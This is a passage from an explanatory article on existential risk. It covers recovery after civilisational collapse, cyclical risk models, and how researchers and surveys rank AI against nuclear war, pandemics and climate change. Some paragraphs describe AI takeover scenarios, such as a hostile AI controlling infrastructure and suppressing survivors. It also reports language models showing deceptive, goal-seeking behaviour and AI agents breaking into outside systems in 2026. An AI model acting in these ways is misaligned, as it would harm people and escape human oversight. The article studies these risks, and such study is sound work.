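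MacAskill expects a culture that had lived through such a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting and open-minded about morality. He also thinks the world is more democratic today than it would be in most reruns of history. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, finds this too confident. Democracies such as Australia and New Zealand might be among the countries least damaged by a nuclear war. If democratic societies also grow faster, one of them might industrialise first and spread its institutions. OscarD also counts about four independent origins of democracy, which suggests that democracy is rare but could arise again. The count depends on an AI model's ratings of 74 past civilisations, and OscarD calls it weak evidence.

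Some historical evidence supports the idea that free societies last. According to *Democratic Resilience*, part of a literature review on societal collapse, societies where more people took part in decisions tended to recover better from major disasters such as large volcanic eruptions. But those disasters were much smaller than a global collapse, and a society can recover well without becoming the most powerful one afterwards.

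David Denkenberger, who helped classify the AI disasters described earlier, raised a further problem in a comment on OscarD's essay. Bad values might fade in time, but if they prevailed while people were building a very powerful AI, the AI could make them permanent. A global dictatorship could do the same. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe even if technology had fully recovered.

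### What if AI caused the collapse?

After a collapse caused by AI, the survivors' prospects would depend largely on whether the system was still running. If it had its own power stations, factories and robots, there might be no reset. Survivors could farm only where it let them, and it could break up any group that became strong enough to threaten it. The calculation with 80 groups would be badly misleading, because they would all face the same opponent. One commenter on Rodriguez's study expected most of the extinction risk from war to come from future arsenals, including billions of drones that could hunt survivors even in bunkers.

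An AI that still depended on human industry might shut down power grids and payment systems, then stop running when its own data centres lost electricity. Hunger could kill billions of people, but the climate would be no worse than before, and most roads, tools and printed books would survive. Apart from the number of deaths, this would be more like Rodriguez's mildest case than her nuclear ones. The AI might still exist in storage, though, and people who repaired a data centre could restart it without understanding what it was.

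AI could also lead to collapse without attacking anyone. OscarD imagines two countries racing to build a superintelligence. The country that is behind starts a war out of fear, and the resulting nuclear winter reduces the world's population to less than a billion. Nobody has built the superintelligence by then, so once the survivors' descendants had rebuilt the computer industry, they would again face the choice of whether to build one.

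They might reach that point faster than their ancestors did, because libraries that preserved books on farming and medicine could also preserve books on computing. Survivors who knew what had happened might try to ban AI. Rodriguez argues that rejecting technology could stop recovery only if every group kept to it, despite the advantage to any group that gave in. A permanent ban on AI would face the same problem. MacAskill sees some hope that a catastrophe would make people more cautious, but he expects the effect to be small and thinks it could even make them less cautious.

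### Passing through the dangerous period again

A civilisation that recovered from collapse would again be able to destroy itself and would not yet be safe. Some models of humanity's future therefore allow for repeated cycles. In these models, humanity moves from pre-industrial life to industry and then into a dangerous period, when it has technology that could destroy it. From there it may reach lasting safety, suffer an existential catastrophe, or collapse and start again.

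In the simplest version, the odds are the same each time. Let s be the chance of getting through the dangerous period safely, c the chance of collapse, and r the chance of recovering from a collapse and reaching the dangerous period again. The chance of ever reaching safety, P, is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of collapsing, recovering and succeeding later:

P = s + c × r × P, so P = s ÷ (1 − c × r)

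Suppose that s is 70% and c is 20%, which leaves a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe on each passage, and that r is 90%. P is then about 85%. Just after a collapse, it would be 90% of that, or about 77%. In this version, a collapse lowers humanity's chances only because humanity might never recover.

But a second attempt might well be harder, because people would have less coal and more damage to deal with. If every later attempt had a 50% chance of success and a 30% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, humanity's overall chance of success would be about 81% today and about 55% after a collapse. Most of that drop would come from the greater danger after recovery. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The second attempt could also be easier, if people had learned from the first.

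More detailed models follow the dangerous period year by year, so they can include smaller setbacks. If the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year, a depression that delays progress by ten years adds about two percentage points to the total risk. If a collapse would reduce humanity's prospects by a fifth, the depression reduces them by about 0.4% on average.

All these models need a definition of lasting safety, usually settlements around more than one star, on the assumption that no single disaster could reach them all. That assumption works for nuclear war and pandemics, but a hostile AI might be able to follow people to other stars.

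If humanity may need several attempts, what each civilisation leaves for the next also matters. Coal left in the ground could help many later societies, while faster rebuilding would mainly help the next one. A nuclear war could be worse than a pandemic that killed the same number of people, because it would destroy libraries and machinery that survivors of the pandemic could still use.

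## How do researchers rank AI against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?

Researchers who rank hazards by the chance of an existential catastrophe usually put AI first or joint first, ahead of engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes come far behind. However, nuclear war and pandemics rank at least as high as AI on the chance of killing many millions of people. The evidence for the risk from AI is also among the weakest.

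### What 200,000 years of survival can show

The risk of extinction from natural hazards is the easiest to put a limit on, because humanity has survived them for so long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used that record to estimate the highest plausible yearly chance of natural extinction. Their method did not require a list of hazards, so the limit also covers natural dangers that nobody has discovered yet.

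Let p be the chance of natural extinction in one year, and T the number of years humanity has survived. If p has stayed the same throughout, the chance of lasting that long is (1 − p)^T. One of their limits is the value of p that would have given humanity only a 10% chance of lasting so long:

(1 − p)^T = 0.1, so p = 1 − 0.1^(1/T), or about 2.3 ÷ T

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which puts the upper limit on natural extinction risk at about 1 in 87,000 a year. Counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the limit to about 1 in 870,000 a year. Over a century, these limits come to roughly 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700, and the true risk could be far lower than either. Rodriguez's pessimistic case used a more cautious limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, which excludes only risks so high that humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance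 of surviving this long.

People can only do this calculation if their ancestors survived, so the long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If the risk of extinction had been very high, the few species that reached that stage would have done so quickly and would have a short record. A long record is therefore still evidence of a low risk. In their simplest model, correcting for this bias moves the limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 at most. The bias becomes severe only if a species needs an almost fixed time, close to 200,000 years, to develop science. They find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, long before these became widespread in Europe.

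Fossils support the same conclusion. Other species of early human typically lasted about 620,000 years, or nearly a million after correcting for gaps in the record. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but people have evidently survived them, including Toba's 74,000 years ago.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objects to the assumption that the risk from natural hazards has stayed the same. He accepts that these hazards are probably about as common as they have been for most of human history, but people now live very differently. A solar storm that foragers would hardly have noticed could damage the power grids that billions of people depend on. Baum identifies space weather, natural pandemics and objects that might hit the Earth as potentially large risks. Mani, Erwin and Johnson, in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, also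 argue that natural risks have grown as societies have become more complex.

Baum's objection matters more for collapse than for extinction. Foragers had no civilisation to lose, so we can't use most of the 200,000 years to judge how easily one falls. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and today's closely connected economy is much younger. With T = 10,000, the same formula gives a limit of about 2.3% a century for a worldwide collapse, 20 times the limit for extinction.

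Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have a good reply on extinction itself. If a natural disease had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, modern conditions such as air travel would have to have made it at least 14 times more dangerous than the record allows, so people would be responsible for most of the risk. Baum might not disagree, since he suggests that researchers could drop the distinction between natural and human-made risks.

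New technologies have no comparable record. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and T = 81 gives an upper limit of about 1 in 36 a year, or 94% over a century, which rules out almost nothing. For an AI capable of overpowering humanity, T is zero. Survival so far therefore cannot show that either risk is low, though this doesn't mean that either is high. Researchers have to assess both risks with other arguments.

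Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that this conclusion "relies far more on speculation". President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from all natural causes combined.

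### Ord's table

The best-known ranking is in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, where he estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. MichaelA (2020) discusses Ord's main estimates in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals ("unaligned" AI) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
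| Human-made risks that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as lasting dictatorship or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord puts the total risk at 1 in 6, or about 17%, close to the 18% that results from combining the individual risks as if they were independent. More than half of the total comes from AI, and most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and from dangers that are vague or unknown. Nuclear war and climate change together contribute about 0.2 percentage points. Ord's total also allows for people taking these risks more seriously in future than they do now.

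Ord explained his reasoning in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). For AI, he multiplied two guesses, a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. His argument for the second guess was much like the chimpanzee comparison that Carlsmith found suggestive, though Ord counted the human ability to learn and work together as well as intelligence. A reader who keeps the second guess but now thinks such an AI is almost certain to arrive gets a risk of nearly 20%.

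The important difference between engineered and natural pandemics is intent, and Ord put the risk from engineered ones more than 300 times higher. Evolution favours viruses that spread, and killing the host helps a virus only if that helps the virus spread. A weapons programme or an apocalyptic cult, however, may be trying to kill as many people as possible. Armies seldom want to kill everyone, and the cults that might want to have far fewer resources. Ord attributed little of the risk to research that makes existing viruses more dangerous in order to study them, because the altered virus would still be fairly similar to the wild one. He based his figure for natural pandemics on humanity's survival record. He thought modern travel has made people less safe but medicine and more widely spread settlements have made them safer, and he wasn't sure how these changes balance.

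He put nuclear war low because he knew of no scientific account in which existing arsenals would cause extinction, and no solid account of how a war would end civilisation for good. On climate change, he looked for a way warming could make the whole planet uninhabitable. A paper in *Nature* had found that carbon dioxide alone could not make Earth's oceans boil away, as Venus's may have done. A less extreme outcome, with about 40°C of warming, also seemed unlikely, but researchers were less sure.

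Ord warned that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The risk from AI could then be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and from engineered pandemics about 1% to 10%, so pandemics could rank above AI. Nuclear war and climate change would still rank below both, at 0.3% or less. MichaelA thought a factor of three was remarkably precise for such a subject. If the real uncertainty is a factor of 10 or more, the whole ranking is open to doubt.

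MichaelA also questioned what the AI entry covers. Ord mostly described a system that seizes control, but he also mentioned a slow transfer of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of AI. If the 1 in 10 covers only a system seizing control, the total for AI should be higher. MichaelA was also surprised that "other environmental damage", which includes overpopulation and the loss of species, was given the same risk as nuclear war and ten times that of natural pandemics.

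### What has moved since 2020

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described how the four main risks had changed but gave no new estimates. He had rounded his earlier estimates, mostly to the nearest factor of 10, and did not think any of the risks had changed by that much.

He thought the risk from climate change had gone down. Emissions were following a much lower path than the worst scenario, on which many of the most alarming predictions depended. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the world warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Under the old range, there was about a 1 in 6 chance of more than 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from that possibility. People had made the world safer by cutting emissions, while the new estimate showed that the climate had always been less sensitive than scientists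 had feared.

Ord thought nuclear risk had gone up. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. He expected the number of warheads to rise after decades of decline, perhaps greatly. That would weaken the main reason for his low estimate, which depended on the size of existing arsenals.

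The news on pandemics was mixed. Researchers developed several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was about ten years. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky virus research carried on much as before. AI could also help more people learn how to make a dangerous pathogen, which would increase the chance that one of the very few people who want to cause a catastrophe is able to.

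For AI, Ord weighed better public policy against a race between some of the world's largest companies. He also took some comfort in the move from game-playing programs to language models. The game-playing programs had been trained to defeat opponents, without any grounding in human values, whereas language models had been trained on an enormous amount of writing about right and wrong and were not inherently agents pursuing goals. But by November 2025, according to the summary of his interview in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord was describing goal-seeking and even deceptive behaviour in language models, which he attributed to further training by trial and error.

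He has not publicly changed his total. The Generalist's introduction to a later podcast with him still puts it at roughly 1 in 6, but calls the outcome a "civilization-ending catastrophe". This is looser than his own description, since people might rebuild a civilisation that had ended.

### Do other lists agree?

For the earlier *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) questioned people at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. They asked how likely each hazard was, before 2100, to kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. The table gives the median answers.

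| Hazard | 1 million dead | 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. AI ties for the highest median for extinction but has the lowest in this table for killing a million people. Its medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, which suggests that many respondents thought an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. Respondents thought natural pandemics were very likely to kill a million people but very unlikely to kill everyone.

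Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and their list did not include climate change. *Database of existential risk estimates* quotes the biologists Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who called the survey's estimates "likely highly subjective and unreliable". The high figure for nanotechnology is another reason for caution. Nanotechnology ranked level with AI in 2008, but Ord's table includes it only as one of several "other" risks.

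ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the survey's 19% is similar to Ord's 1 in 6. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk*, described estimates of 10–20% for the century as fairly typical. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom all worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the figures have circulated among a small group of researchers who read one another's work. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, who listed 12 threats to civilisation for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2015, gave very different figures from Ord's.

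Users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens a chance of nearly 10% each of killing at least 10% of humanity this century. They put the chance of killing at least 95% at about 7% for AI, 0.9% for engineered pathogens and 0.4% for nuclear war. Combining these forecasts with Rodriguez's judgements about whether survivors would die out gives a chance of extinction of about 2.8% for AI, 0.3% for nuclear war, 0.2% for engineered pathogens and 0.01% for climate change.

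Nuclear war ranks just above pathogens here, unlike in Ord's table, because the calculation assumes that a war would also ruin the survivors' infrastructure or climate. The forecasts also contradict each other. The users gave a 4% chance to *any* catastrophe that killed at least 95% of people, although they had given AI alone about 7%. This shows that even people who forecast regularly are not firmly committed to such numbers, though it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

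A 2022 law required the US government to assess catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. In response, the RAND Corporation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) studied six of them. It described each hazard's worst consequences, what is known about its likelihood and how good the evidence is, but did not put all six on a single scale of probability.

| Hazard | What RAND found about likelihood | Evidence |
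|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An impact causing global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; weaker on global effects |
| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, less certain later |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
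| Pandemics | Natural outbreaks set to increase | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

Ranking these hazards by the quality of the evidence puts AI last and asteroids near the top, almost the reverse of Ord's order. That ranking is useful for deciding what to do next. Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans where the evidence is good enough to support them and more research where it is not. Weak evidence is not a sign of either a low or a high risk. Willis and colleagues also judge that the risks from asteroids and volcanoes will hold steady or fall over the next decade, while the other four appear to be rising. They could not say how much the AI risk is increasing.

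Their assessment also says that ecological damage from a nuclear war could cause human extinction. The later RAND study of AI and extinction found no plausible way for this to happen with existing weapons, so RAND itself has not settled the question.

ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 literature review is more cautious than Ord's table about nearly every hazard except AI. He knows of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic could kill everyone. By one estimate, a nuclear war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests, but another team expects much less smoke. He thinks direct extinction is unlikely in either case. For engineered pathogens, he cites both Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's judgement that the chance of full extinction is "extremely low", though not zero.

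Some newer dangers are harder to dismiss. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and so might the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, but that Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". According to one model, very high levels of carbon dioxide could break up some clouds and add another 8°C of warming.

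ÓhÉigeartaigh gives no probability of his own for extinction through AI. He thinks that technologies nobody has developed yet may be the greatest direct risk. This view fits Ord's high figure for unforeseen dangers, but it is almost impossible to check.

### How the measure decides the order

A ranking of hazards can look right on one measure and wrong on another, as two invented examples show. Hazard A has a 10% chance of killing a billion people. If that happens, there is a 1% chance that the survivors never recover, so the overall chance of permanent ruin is 0.1%. Hazard B has a 0.5% chance of killing all 8 billion people and otherwise does no harm.

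| Measure | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe of any kind | 10% | 0.5% |
| Expected deaths | 0.10 × 1 billion = 100 million | 0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Hazard A has the higher expected death toll, but hazard B poses five times the existential risk. A health minister and a philosopher could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about which hazard deserves more money. Nuclear war is more like A, while AI, as most of these researchers imagine it, is more like B.

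The existential ranking also counts a disaster people recover from as doing no lasting harm. Baum proposes giving each kind of catastrophe a weight from 0 (no long-term loss) to 1 (a loss as great as extinction). In the example, hazard A has a 9.9% chance of a disaster that falls short of permanent ruin. If such a disaster had a weight of 0.04, meaning it reduced humanity's long-term prospects by 4%, A's total long-term harm would be about 0.1% + 9.9% × 0.04, or 0.5%, the same as B's. With any higher weight, A would rank higher than B on both measures.

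The ranking of real hazards therefore depends heavily on how well civilisation would recover. Ord and Bostrom think survivors would very probably recover in most cases, which keeps the weight small and leaves AI well ahead. Baum is less optimistic and says researchers have done little work on the question. Anyone who expects the world to be worse after a nuclear war, even once rebuilt, has reason to rank nuclear war higher.

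### Why rank by permanence at all?

The main reason is Parfit's, that extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. A second reason is that these risks are neglected, because people who are not yet born can't vote or pay for protection, and governments are used to preparing for disasters they have already seen. In 2020, according to Wiblin and colleagues, the international agreement that bans biological weapons had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. The MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear arms control before it withdrew. Extra money may do more good where there is so little already, but neglect doesn't make a hazard more likely.

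Critics answer that concern for hypothetical people can draw attention away from catastrophes happening now, especially to indigenous and other marginalised peoples. That is a fair complaint about priorities, and nobody has to accept Parfit's view of the future. However, someone who counts only people alive today could still rank AI highly, because a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. For them, the dispute is mostly about whether the 1% figure is believable.

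David Thorstad, who doubts that AI progress will keep accelerating, thinks some of these risks have been greatly exaggerated. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, he has criticised Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high. Newer evidence on climate change supports him, and Ord has since come to think that risk is lower. On pandemics, Ord would reply that the record of natural outbreaks is a poor guide to a disease designed to kill. That explains why the risk should be higher than the natural one, but not why it should be 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 3,000. Removing both hazards from Ord's table would lower the combined total only from about 18% to 15%, because AI and unforeseen risks account for most of it.

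Thorstad also argues that high estimates of risk can make it *less* valuable to reduce the risk now. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1 in 6 in every century. Humanity can then expect to complete only five more centuries on average:

(5/6) ÷ (1/6) = 5

If people removed all of this century's risk, but every later century stayed as dangerous as before, the expected number of centuries humanity survives would rise from five to six. The extra century would be well worth having, but it is far short of the billion years in Parfit's argument. The chance of surviving ten centuries in a row at that level of risk is only about 16%.

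Ord responds that the danger won't stay this high. He thinks this dangerous period can last only a handful of centuries, because people will either reduce the risks or fail to survive them. If the risk fell to 1 in 1,000 per century after this one, humanity could expect to complete about 833 centuries. Making the present century completely safe would raise that to 1,000, a gain of 167.

The reply works only if risk is likely to fall later. Showing that a period of high risk can't last is not enough, because it could end in catastrophe. Someone who claims enormous value for reducing AI risk therefore has to believe both that the present is very dangerous and that the future will be very safe. Some people believe that a well-controlled AI would itself make the future safe, but that adds another uncertain prediction to the argument. All this affects how much more any of these hazards should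 matter than malaria or poverty, but not how the hazards rank against each other within this century.

### Hazards that make each other worse

Listing hazards separately can also hide how they combine. Some past mass extinctions had several causes. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the modern example of a world that is recovering from nuclear war and lacks the resources to deflect an asteroid. The first consequence RAND lists for AI is that it could amplify nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

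Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century. Without a war, the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe is 1%. With one, it is 6%, because governments build biological weapons and stop cooperating on public health. The overall chance is:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%

A list would put the whole 2% under pandemics and nothing under war, yet preventing the war would halve the risk.

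Ord allows for this, though not in the main entries of his table. He told Wiblin and colleagues that great-power war adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the next century. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war, because a great-power war could also raise other risks, such as that from biological weapons. A government that looked only at his nuclear war figure would badly underestimate the value of preventing a great-power war.

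Interactions between risks do not make extinction easy, however, and ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that it is hard to assign probabilities to complicated combinations. Listing the risks separately is also useful in practice because they need different measures, such as vaccines for pandemics and arms treaties for nuclear war. Counting interactions would probably raise war and climate change in Ord's ranking more than it would lower AI, because AI can cause a catastrophe by itself and also make the others more likely.

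## How likely do AI researchers and forecasters think an AI catastrophe is?

AI researchers' and forecasters' estimates range from well below 1% to 50% or more. In surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 5% in 2023 and 10% at the end of 2024. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. One safety researcher at Anthropic puts the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%.

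Some of this disagreement arises because the questions differ. Some estimates cover only extinction, while one panel counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. The panel's forecasts stop in 2030, others run to 2100, and many have no end date. But people also disagree widely when they answer the same question.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The participants estimated the chances of global disasters and of dozens of nearer-term events, explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade each other, earning money if they succeeded.

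In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000, so it did not require every human being to die.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, counting all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the experts' median was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

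The institute notes that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points, but the ratios between their estimates are much more alike. Experts put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The superforecasters were therefore much less worried than the experts about both risks, and the gap looks bigger for AI largely because the experts' estimate was higher.

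Superforecasters, like Ord, ranked AI as the greatest risk, but by a smaller margin. Their estimate for AI was about five times their estimate for nuclear war, while Ord's was a hundred times his. Ord ranked engineered pathogens above nuclear war, but the superforecasters put them well below it, at only 0.01%. Several readers of the announcement found this surprising, and one thought the nuclear estimate was too high.

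The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has long treated AI as a major danger. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, but nobody tested the participants' personalities.

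People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological threats, so a participant's general outlook may have influenced all three. Very few participants changed their minds. Some later blamed the format, because they had to argue through written comments with teammates they knew mostly by anonymous usernames. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting so long for a reply that they had forgotten the details.

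In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the format probably affected the tournament less, since most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems likely, but even a tenfold effect on one group would be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI.

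### What do people who publish AI research think?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, whether or not they have written about AI's dangers. Its surveys therefore represent the whole field better than the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, which mostly went to people already working on AI safety and governance.

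*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. One version of a question asked for the probability, with no end date, that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered this version, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

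The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. Newspapers can therefore correctly report the same survey as "5%" or "16%", although neither number describes a view that most researchers share.

AI Impacts asked about outcomes this bad in four ways. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth, which was about people being unable to control future AI systems. A disaster caused by loss of control is only one of the disasters that AI could cause, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the different versions, so the medians could differ this way without anyone contradicting themselves, but naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

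Critics have objected to the subject as well as the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. But respondents could answer 0%, and at least one in twenty did. A more serious worry is that people who fear AI may have been more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues checked for this as far as they could and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, though such checks can't show what those who didn't respond believed.

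The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the method and the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, about 10% of the recipients responded, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to the quartiles that Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

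The median had doubled in about a year, but this exaggerates the change in opinion. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them raise their estimates. It only just reached 10% in 2024, when 51% of respondents across three versions of the question gave that answer or a higher one. In 2023 the share had been between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. Researchers had probably become only somewhat more worried.

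The wording of questions also affected their forecasts of AI progress. The 2024 respondents thought there was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every *occupation*, the date was 2098. Portfolio notes that even AI Impacts finds the size of this 56-year gap hard to explain. Someone who expects such machines in 2042 expects much less time to solve safety problems than someone who expects them in 2098, and the survey doesn't show which date respondents had in mind when they estimated the risk.

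The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its list from. It's hard to say which way this biases the result, because company researchers know the newest systems best but have also chosen to build them.

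In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This is weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is, because one person might want a slowdown at a 2% risk of extinction while another might accept 20% for the sake of the benefits.

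### A panel that counted smaller disasters

In June 2026, a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of these risks.

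The panel included academics, policy advisers and people from industry, and its members came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The study ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The XPT's threshold of 10% of humanity dying is about 800 times higher than a million deaths. The financial threshold is even easier to meet, since Hurricane Katrina alone did enough damage. None of these outcomes has to be permanent, so the panel's figures are not estimates of existential risk.

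The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists other high figures for weapons and cyberattacks (21%), concentration of power (18%), competition between developers or states (16.6%) and false information (12.8%). These figures should not be added together because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competition may also lead a company to release a dangerous system.

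Panel members may also have imagined very different events. For the same risk, one expert might think of a stock market crash and another of a permanent dictatorship, and only the dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

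The panel's main figures assume that governments and companies add no new precautions against AI risks. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" precautions instead, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The study is therefore most useful for choosing which dangers to work on over the next few years.

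### People who give their own number

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told BBC radio in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. This is probably the best-known personal estimate, but a statement from September 2026 received more news coverage.

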